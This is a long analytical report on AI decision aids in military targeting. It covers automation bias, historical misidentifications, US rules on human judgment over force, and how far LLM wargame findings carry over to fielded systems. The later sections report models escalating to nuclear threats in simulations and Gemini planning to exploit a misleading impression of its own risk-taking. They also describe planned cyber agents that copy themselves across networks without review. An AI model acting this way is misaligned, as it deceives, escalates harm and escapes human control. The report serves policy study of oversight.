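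After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to look and some of the aircraft's features hidden. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could then keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

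Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This includes rounds where the advice agreed with them and they had little reason to switch, so it understates how often they gave way when the advice contradicted them. If the advice was right half the time, no better than a coin toss, it would have contradicted about half of their first answers, however accurate those were. Participants would then have switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

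Participants averaged 2.65 out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so it was reasonable for them to think that almost any adviser knew more. The switching rate also counts changes to right and wrong answers alike, so it measures how much people relied on advice, and only indirectly whether they relied on it too much.

People who know a little about AI seem to trust it most. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of, familiarity with and experience with AI into one score. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest score, 25% for those with a moderate score and 16% for those with the highest.

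If that is right, a two-hour introduction to a new targeting tool could make officers more credulous. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with high scores may differ in other ways. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and the highest score was 0.86, so the low rate among high scorers is based on comparatively few people.

Other effects were smaller than one might expect. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points, and the harder rounds raised it by 3.5. Skill reduced switching slightly. Each correct practice round lowered the rate by about one point, so the rate for someone with a perfect practice score was about 5.5 points lower than for someone who got every round wrong.

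Trained people may do better than the public. In May 2025, a similar experiment compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The results contradict the fear that AI decision aids will necessarily cause more military accidents. But the cadets were answering a survey about a hypothetical target. They weren't tired or under fire, and most have never had to approve a real strike. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) also warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors.

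Explanations are a popular remedy, and some DASH tools gave reasons for their rankings. DefenseScoop reports that this gave battle managers more confidence in their decisions, which helps only if the recommendation is right. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in civilian tasks such as judging the tone of product reviews, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. A sentence such as "this weapon has the range and is ready to launch" would make the infrared plan more persuasive without mentioning the cloud. A list of the conditions the software hadn't checked would probably help more.

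People can also trust software too little. The War Zone reported that in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. So a reviewer who rejects many proposals isn't necessarily checking them well.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

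The Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, wasn't working. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a returning friendly aircraft.

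A human was in the loop and had more time than many drone-defence operators will get. She could have refused to fire, but almost everything she could see came from the system that had made the mistake. If she waited and the software was right, the missile might hit her own unit.

In the second accident, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the software reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the battery to ready its launchers, which were on standby, thinking she would decide later whether to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

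Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. They also point to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Those defaults matter as much as the crews' psychology, because even a sceptical operator might fail to stop a system that fires unless she intervenes.

Ignoring the software isn't a solution. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. Unlike the Patriot crews, who needed a reason to doubt their display, the *Vincennes* crew needed to read theirs properly.

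### Lavender

The best-known account of rushed review concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in its war in Gaza. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine, that Lavender used machine learning to rate how likely each person in Gaza was to be a militant, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Nothing in the account suggests that Lavender used a language model.

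According to these officers, the military began to rely on Lavender's list after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the software about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and was little more than a stamp of approval. Officers often checked only that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks and a woman's name meant a mistake.

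The Israeli military denies this account. It says that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also says that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The officers were anonymous and no outsider has seen the approval records, so outsiders can't confirm either side's version. The two accounts of the review could both be true, because a military can require independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it.

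If the officers are right, the check was weak for reasons besides its speed. At 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been there by mistake, and confirming that a target was male would have caught almost none of the men among them. A policeman with the same name as a militant would have passed the check however long it took. The officers also said they were not required to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

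### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers most need independent information. The Tornado crew, the officers who described Lavender and a battle manager looking at the infrared plan had different amounts of time, but each needed a fact that the software didn't have or didn't show. A weather map next to the plan might be enough for the battle manager. The source has to be truly separate from the software. Reviewers also have to know what the software doesn't check, which staff did not know before the Minab strike.

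Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the machine's may also help. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment had to commit to an identification before they saw any advice, so they at least knew when they disagreed with it. Someone who sees the recommendation first may never form their own opinion. Asking for an answer first would be too slow for every strike or incoming drone, but commanders could require it for a random sample of cases.

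Time helps a reviewer use the available information, but extra time does little for someone who has nothing to look up. A well-designed screen can make 30 seconds more useful than five minutes of searching. The time a reviewer needs therefore depends on the task, and a general minimum would be arbitrary. A better test is whether a typical reviewer can open the evidence, find a planted mistake and reject the proposal before the deadline.

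The number of cases determines how much of that time is left. In the MASH trial, one officer said that his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for a single task, and that with the software it could finish five or six in the same period. That leaves about ten minutes for each. The Air Force could instead have let the team spend half an hour on each task, which would still double its output. Maven's target of a thousand decisions an hour suggests that militaries will be tempted to use all the time saved to do more tasks.

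Finally, reviewers need the authority to refuse, and refusing has to be a realistic choice. According to Abraham's sources, officers had to treat Lavender's recommendations much like orders. An officer who objected would slow down a campaign that her superiors wanted to speed up. A commander who counts approved targets but ignores justified rejections will also discourage refusal, even without issuing an order.

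A base under a mass drone attack can't meet these conditions. If its commander lets the software fire, he shouldn't describe the operator as a safeguard against misidentification, because that protection comes from the tests and limits imposed beforehand.

### Override rates

No military appears to publish how often operators override its targeting or planning software. The Air Force is well placed to start, since it collected data on operators' performance in the second DASH round, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The simulations are unclassified, so secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold override rates than it would be for real strikes.

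Override rates alone wouldn't show how well people check the software's recommendations. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 plans, three of which are unusable, and each rejects three. Both have an override rate of 3%, but one may have caught every unusable plan while the other rejected three good ones and approved all the unusable ones.

Trial organisers could measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airport security does this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices. If the software is right 97% of the time, a trial would need about 670 plans to produce 20 natural errors, but organisers could plant 20 in an afternoon. If reviewers caught 16 of them, the true detection rate would probably be between 56% and 94%. That range is wide, but narrower than anything the public has now. A good first error to plant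 would be a plan that aims an infrared weapon at a target under cloud.

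## US rules on human judgment over force

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires evidence that operators can exercise judgment over certain weapons. Tests with planted errors would be one way to provide it. But the directive covers only weapons and exempts many of those, so it barely applies to software that finds targets, ranks them and drafts plans. It replaced a 2012 version, and President Trump ordered another update in June 2026, but no new version appears to have been published by early December.

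### What counts as autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who can stop them, count as autonomous too. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. It may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator selects and time the shot.

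The operator can select a group instead of a single target, but it has to be a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, and not all tanks of a given model. For drones commanded in plain language, the category therefore depends on the order. If a commander picks out one truck on a video feed and sends a drone after it, the drone is semi-autonomous. If she orders drones to destroy any truck of a certain model within five kilometres, the software selects the targets and the drones are autonomous. An order to hit "the truck by the shed" is harder to classify when there are two sheds, because she meant one truck but the software decided which one.

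The word "intended" ties the category to how the military plans to use a weapon, not just to what the weapon can do. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the military fields some weapons that could act autonomously as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy.

### "Appropriate levels"

The directive's central standard is that a weapon's design must allow its users "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for not defining "appropriate". The wording dates from 2012 and, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, has been a centrepiece of the US position in UN talks.

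There is a reasonable case for leaving the word undefined, since no single minimum review time would suit both a planned bombing raid and a mortar attack. But the Pentagon could set criteria without setting a minimum time, for example by requiring every programme to state who judges what, when and with what evidence.

The verb "allow" weakens the standard further. A weapon can meet it if the operator is able to exercise judgment, even if she approves everything. The directive also requires operators to have certified training in exercising such judgment, and anyone who uses these weapons to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war. Under the ethical principles for AI that the directive applies to these weapons, personnel will also exercise "appropriate levels of judgment", but none of these rules requires a person to approve each attack.

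The directive defines weapons that attack without further human input and sets out how to get them approved. Pentagon officials sometimes describe it as if it required a human in the loop. One told the news site NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is wrong, or at best uses "in the loop" very loosely.

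Some of its less famous requirements are more useful. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A drone that has lost its radio link could meet this requirement with an approval that expires. The operator's screen must clearly show which actions the system will perform and which the operator must perform. Software changes made after the first operational tests require further testing, which would apply if a company replaced the language model inside an orchestrator.

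### The senior review

Autonomous weapons that don't qualify for an exemption need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first review and its acquisition chief for the second.

In the first review, reviewers check, among other things, whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before the weapon is fielded, they must verify that tests have shown the weapon, its screens and the training for it allow operators to exercise appropriate judgment. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these requirements in cases of "urgent military need". The defense authorization act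 for 2026, the annual law that sets military policy, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of such waivers.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. Supervised autonomous weapons that target only equipment, not people, are also exempt when they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, or when they defend deployed drones. The exemption also covers jammers and other non-lethal systems that act against equipment without physical force.

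Drone defences can therefore skip the senior review even if the software fires unless someone stops it, and a person may have only seconds to do so. The exemption is understandable given how little a person could do in that time, but it makes the ordinary legal and safety reviews more important, and the Pentagon is speeding those up. A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September asks for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also stops the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. Ten days may be enough for a lawyer to read test results, but not to measure how often a new system mistakes a friendly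 helicopter for a threat.

### Software that only recommends

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and "systems that are not weapon systems". It also excludes mines and unguided munitions, which matter less here. Applied to the kinds of system that armed forces are now building or buying, the 2023 text gives roughly these results:

| Software or weapon | Category | Senior review? |
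|---|---|---|
| Maven or Agent Network, proposing targets | Outside the directive, or semi-autonomous if part of a weapon system | No |
| Drone sent to hit one truck an officer picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone sent to hit any truck of a given model | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Base defence that fires at a mass drone attack unless stopped | Autonomous but exempt | No |
| Unarmed drone that chooses where to look | Outside | No |
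| Army cyber agents, for defence or attack | Outside | No |

Software that recommends targets can be exempt from the senior review in two ways. The directive doesn't apply if the Pentagon treats the software as separate from any weapon. If it is treated as part of a weapon system, that system can point out and prioritise targets and still count as semi-autonomous, which exempts it from the review, provided that an operator selects the target. Under the Pentagon's stated limits, Agent Network could therefore narrow three hundred trucks to three without needing the review, because a commander would still pick the one to strike.

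This gap is understandable, since the directive sets rules for weapons and three senior officials can't approve every database that a targeting cell uses. But it means that the Pentagon's most demanding review focuses most on the last step before a strike, and nobody has to submit the agent that selects the commander's evidence for that review.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so the Army's planned attack agents could copy themselves across foreign networks without the directive's limits on time and area, unless another rule imposes them. Human Rights Watch notes that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

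Softer guidance covers AI projects that aren't weapons. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, including "real-time monitoring". The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 10 officials in charge of 10 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. The sample is small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage. The division that helps teach the guidelines was also understaffed, having filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026.

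### The update that hasn't appeared

Trump ordered the update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. Tan described the update as still pending in July. No outlet appears to have reported a new version since, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it. For now, the 2023 text is the best public guide to the rules.

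The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what might change. The new directive should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "human judgment", but it requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition. The Pentagon could still easily keep the old standard alongside this requirement.

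Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, isn't especially worried. He told NOTUS that the current text was meant to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in its weapons. Commanders have a strong motive to reject a missile that might hit their own troops, but less reason to reject an agent whose omissions they may never discover.

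Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an organisation to use the weapons. On 30 November, officials set deadlines in an internal memo for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon wants to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing authority if Congress doesn't pass the legislation the planners want.

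### A doctrine about the future

In April 2026, two months before Trump's memorandum, the military revised its joint targeting doctrine, the procedures US forces use to decide what to attack. The document isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it, so the public knows about its contents from Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, whose reporters read it.

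A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice "a human initiates actions". It adds that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also warns that relying on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which the doctrine doesn't supply.

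How big a change this would be depends on what counts as an action. If it means a strike, the doctrine foresees humans on the loop for lethal force. If it means raising an alert or pointing a camera, AI that initiates actions is close to what the Pentagon has already announced for Agent Network. The passages Bloomberg quotes don't make clear which is meant. Either way, the chapter describes a possible future and doesn't authorise any weapon. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that chose its own targets while someone watched would still need the senior review unless an exemption applied.

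A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". What this promise covers depends on which decisions the Pentagon considers critical. If choosing which targets to show a commander isn't one of them, the promise adds little to the directive.

### What Congress might change

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of this into law. Its draft of the 2027 defence authorization act would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The directive already asks for something similar through its ethical principles for AI, but the Pentagon couldn't drop a statutory requirement on its own. Weapons would also need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe for manual control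 and records of the data and logic behind target selection. A new repository would track failures and near misses.

According to NOTUS, the draft would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That could matter more than the rules on weapons, because it could cover systems such as Maven and Agent Network, which the directive mostly doesn't. Like the directive, the draft doesn't specify what that judgment must involve. Its supporters could fix this by requiring the Pentagon to measure how often reviewers catch bad recommendations.

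The draft bans AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It doesn't ban AI from nuclear targeting, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. An officer could presumably still ask a model for advice. But the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and largely supports its plans for agents.

Enforcement could be a problem. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but Liang reports that the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

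Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, a rival to this approach, would ban certain uses outright, including autonomous weapons that kill without human authorisation. Slotkin was one of several Democrats with separate proposals, and the committee based its text mainly on a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Guardrails Act remains a proposal, and little of its stricter approach to autonomous weapons seems to have reached the committee's draft.

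The 2027 act isn't law yet either. The House committee's version tells the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves it more of the details. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* shows that negotiators were still working on a joint text in late November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the act's future uncertain, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Republicans want to pass their own priorities before they lose control. If the Senate's language fails this time, it has a good chance of returning. Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

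### Anthropic and the limits of a contract

A company that supplies a model can also try to limit its use by contract. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude models were already used in Maven, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

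Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement in February that current models aren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, so the disagreement was partly about timing and who decides when the technology is ready.

The Pentagon replies that commanders should decide. An official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". The argument has some merit, since Anthropic is unelected and an army can't let a supplier switch off its software in the middle of a battle. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because US law doesn't prohibit them. The main restraint is the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite itself.

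Anthropic sued in two courts in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case proceeded. These early rulings concerned how the government may treat a supplier and did not require the Pentagon to buy a model on terms it dislikes.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic's talks failed. The terms it published allow all lawful purposes, but bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That clause may exclude very little, because the directive calls for "appropriate" judgment and doesn't require a person to control each shot. OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, which would keep them off the drones themselves.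 That limit would be firmer, but it can't apply to the open model in the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, because anyone can download and run that model.

The June memorandum makes such limits harder to enforce. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" AI that the military depends on. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text may be slightly narrower, because a contract clause doesn't by itself let a company switch anything off. But if a company can neither see how the military uses its model nor stop it, it can do little except sue to enforce the clause.

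Even if Anthropic had won the whole dispute, its limit on weapons wouldn't have changed much about Maven. People approve Maven's strikes, so it isn't a fully autonomous weapon. Officers could have kept using Claude to summarise intelligence before a rushed approval.

### The UN talks

Governments have been discussing similar questions at the UN for years, under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. When Davidovic wrote in April 2026, the talks had produced a draft text but no treaty. The draft's standard, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", is close to the American one but adds "control". That requirement is harder to meet with a decision made before launch, because "control" suggests that a person can still affect what the weapon does.

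Human Rights Watch wants a new treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Such a treaty could restrict a drone that attacks any truck of a given model. But unless it defined weapons unusually broadly, it would not cover a software agent that picks three trucks out of three hundred and leaves the final choice to an officer.

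## When simulation findings apply to fielded systems

Rules that call for human judgment don't establish how the software would behave when that judgment is brief or missing. The crisis simulations cover the case where it is missing, since nobody in them reviews a language model's choice before it takes effect. Their findings apply directly to very little of what armed forces now use. They fit some planned systems better, and some findings transfer much more easily than others.

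### The systems side by side

| System | Status | Does a language model make the choice? | Who starts the action? | What may the software choose? | What is the reviewer shown? | How long does the reviewer have? | What happens if nobody answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Fielded, used in war | Not in detection, probably not in ranking weapons; yes in summaries and draft plans | Software flags an object, a person takes it further | Labels, rankings, what a summary includes | Labelled imagery, ranked forces, summaries | Not public | Apparently no strike |
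| Agent Network | In development | Probably, in choosing what to raise | The agent | Which matters to raise, which options to present | The options, not what the agent held back | Not public | No strike; lesser actions unclear |
| Lattice, drone defence | Some kits delivered, Army fire control tested | No public sign of it | The software, when it detects a drone | Label, priority, recommended response | A label and a track, perhaps a camera image | Probably seconds | Not public |
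| Fury | Demonstrated by its maker | Yes | The commander, with an order | Routes, timing, which vehicle fits the order | The plan, before a drone finds the target | No fixed limit for the plan, seconds at most for the strike | The plan waits; the strike goes ahead |
| Task Force Lexington | In use on the Army's network | Apparently yes | The agent, within its role | Where to look for intruders, what to report | The agent's finished work | Up to a day | Searches continue; stronger actions probably wait |
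| Project Griffin | Small pilot | Probably | The agent | Which of seven kinds of response to use | Pending actions and a log | Probably very little | Probably the action goes ahead |
| ECHOTRIBBLE | Solicited; the Army has picked a bid | Yes, as planned | Operators, through triggers set in advance | Its route and where to copy itself | The targets and triggers before release | No fixed limit before release, almost none after | The agent carries on |
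| Crisis simulations | Research | Yes | The model, on each turn | An action, usually from a list | Nothing, as there is no reviewer | None | The action takes effect |

The systems already in use all differ importantly from the simulations. People approve Maven's strikes and check the work of Task Force Lexington's agents, and no public evidence shows that Lattice uses a language model. The systems in which a model would choose with little or no human review are a company's demonstration, a small pilot and a plan.

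That could change without anyone building a new weapon. Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026) reports that the Army is paying nine companies a total of $93.6 million for a year's work on applications for NGC2, the network built on Lattice. Soldiers in two divisions already have the software. If one of those applications used a language model to rank targets, these soldiers could receive it in an ordinary software update.

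### What review changes

A simple formula helps to show how much a reviewer matters. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a share $p$ of the software's proposals is bad, people review a share $r$ of all proposals, and reviewers catch a share $d$ of the bad ones they see. The share of proposals that are bad and still go ahead is

$$p(1 - rd)$$

Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals and 5% of them are bad:

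| Review | Bad proposals that go ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Every proposal; reviewers catch 80% of the bad ones | 10 |
| Every proposal; reviewers catch 20% of the bad ones | 40 |
| A fifth of the proposals; reviewers catch 80% of the bad ones they see | 42 |

If people review every proposal, a human is in the loop whether 10 bad proposals get through or 40. Careless review of every proposal stops about as many bad ones as careful review of one in five, and it takes the same staff time if a careful check takes five times as long. Staff can do better by choosing which proposals to review. If the fifth they chose contained 60% of the bad proposals, perhaps because it included every strike near a town, only 26 bad ones would get through.

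Better software can make more difference than better review. In the Air Force's DASH trials, about 30% of one tool's recommendations were unusable, compared with 3% for the best tool in a later round. At those rates, the weaker tool would produce about 300 unusable plans out of 1,000, and reviewers who caught 80% of those would miss about 60. The best tool would produce about 30 without any review. The tools did different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why a commander might be tempted to drop the review.

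The chance of an error also grows over a long crisis. If a model chooses badly on 5% of turns, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one bad choice in ten turns is about 40%. Review that catches 80% of bad choices cuts this to about 10%, but review that catches 20% cuts it only to about 34%.

The formula leaves out options that the software never shows, which even perfect reviewers will miss.

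It also leaves out errors that the reviewer shares. Suppose 20 of the 50 bad proposals come from an outdated database that the reviewer also relies on, as staff did before the Minab strike. Reviewers who catch 80% of the other 30 but none of those 20 would let 26 through instead of 10. A trial with planted errors would not detect this problem unless the organisers planted some in the database.

Finally, review takes time. In the example, carefully reviewing every proposal stops 40 bad ones but delays 950 good ones. That trade-off is worthwhile if the proposals are strikes on parked trucks, but it may be terrible if they are shots at incoming drones.

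### Three conditions

A simulation with no reviewer can at best estimate $p$, because $r$ is zero by design. Its results describe a fielded system directly only if:

1. a language model makes the consequential choice, since otherwise the researchers tested a different kind of software;
2. review seldom changes that choice, so that $rd$ is close to zero;
3. the simulated task resembles the real one, since a model that does well at one task may do badly at another.

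An agent that selects the evidence a commander sees may largely determine which target she picks, even if she makes the final choice. If a system meets every condition except the one about review, a simulation still gives an idea of how many bad proposals reviewers will face, but someone has to measure how many they catch.

Maven doesn't clearly meet any of the conditions. A language model probably doesn't rank the weapons, and a person approves the strike. Maven's language models have more influence when they summarise reports or draft plans, because hurried staff may change little of the text. But the crisis simulations don't test how well a model summarises a month of reports on a warehouse.

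Maven's tools also keep changing. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that a Pentagon task force works alongside units to build AI tools on several platforms, including Maven. One agent it built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and the team asked the officers involved to help spread it. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the base model they tested. By that standard, each of these tools needs its own evaluation.

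Agent Network meets the condition about review because nobody reviews what the agents leave out, so $rd$ is zero for omissions. A language model probably selects what is left out.

None of the crisis simulations tests whether the model raises an important report hidden among thousands, so they provide little evidence about how a model chooses which reports to raise, which may be the least reviewed choice in the programme.

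Lattice may meet the condition about review when an operator has only seconds, but it apparently has no language model to test.

Fury is closer to the simulations, because a language model interprets the order and apparently nobody reviews the strike once the commander has approved the plan. But the simulated leaders chose between threats and concessions, whereas Fury has to identify which truck the commander meant.

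Task Force Lexington's agents less clearly meet the condition about review, because people check their work daily. Each check the Army drops will bring the agents closer to the unreviewed models in the simulations.

Project Griffin's agents would probably get less review. The right test for them is an attack on a practice network rather than a simulated nuclear crisis. The Army may eventually run such tests. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that the Army plans "automated purple teaming", which combines simulated attack and defence, but has given no date for the solicitation.

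If the Army built ECHOTRIBBLE as described, it would meet all three conditions, but only for tests of hacking agents. In a scenario that vendors saw on 24 June, according to Help Net Security, the agent starts on a laptop, finds other targets on the network by itself, and makes copies designed for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC. This is much closer to AI laboratories' cyber tests than to a game between nuclear powers.

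The UK AI Security Institute's hacking test of GPT-6 Astra is therefore more relevant to ECHOTRIBBLE than any of the nuclear results, although the rate it measured wouldn't carry over.

### National decisions and five-second decisions

Most of the simulations test the decisions of national leaders, such as whether to go to war or use nuclear weapons. Governments are least likely to hand these decisions over to software. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. Human review is briefest at much lower levels, where an operator may have five seconds to stop an interceptor, or an agent may block a computer before anyone reviews the action.

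Payne ran his games partly because models could help scholars explore crises, provided the scholars know where the models' reasoning differs from people's. That is a good reason to study simulated leaders, but a different aim from predicting what a drone controller will do.

Some of his findings also depend on having a model on each side. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. In a scenario about an alliance, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of a strategic strike and ended after 16 turns. The outcome depended on the pairing, so it can't be a fixed property of one model. A government that took a model's advice in a real crisis would probably face human decision-makers on the other side.

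Other studies test decisions below the nuclear level. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures how much civilian harm models risk in a simulated military crisis. Half of the 30 possible actions involve physical force, which may have encouraged aggression, a limitation noted in the paper. The simulation also leaves out chance events and uncertain information, both of which matter a great deal when a drone is searching for a truck. The scores are meant for comparing models, not for predicting casualties or the behaviour of models that a military has retrained.

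*WARBENCH* (2026) uses 136 military scenarios to test basic decision-making and compliance with the law, but not "full operational military competence". It also runs models on a laptop's graphics processor to imitate equipment with limited power, which makes it more relevant than the nuclear games to a drone that has lost contact with the large model and must rely on its onboard model. The paper acknowledges that a laptop is only a stand-in for classified military hardware.

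Low-level trouble can also become a national crisis. Payne's simulated accidents, which made some moves more extreme than the models had chosen, come closest to testing this. Several times, a model treated its own accident as an advantage. Gemini, for example, planned to exploit the impression that it was more willing to take risks than it was.

If an Army agent disabled the wrong foreign network, leaders would have to decide whether to admit the mistake. Advice from a model to exploit the mistake could make the crisis worse, even though they would be free to ignore it.

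### Escalation, variation and wording

Readiness to escalate is the simulation finding that applies least to fielded systems, because it depends on a rival, a goal and a choice of threats, which a network agent doesn't have in the same form. GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear use ranged from under 2% to 100% across studies, so none of those rates is a sensible guess for a new system.

The finding matters more for tools that draft plans, because these tools help determine which options a commander considers. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal. A recommendation that a model makes only occasionally can also appear often when a tool lists several options. If a tool asks a model for three independent drafts, and the model recommends a nuclear threat in 8% of its answers, the lowest rate in their study, at least one draft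 will include a threat about 22% of the time. At the study's highest rate, 22% of answers, this happens about 53% of the time.

A commander may want a forceful option on the list, so including one isn't necessarily a fault. But she should know that the tool often includes one, and that this is weak evidence that the situation calls for force.

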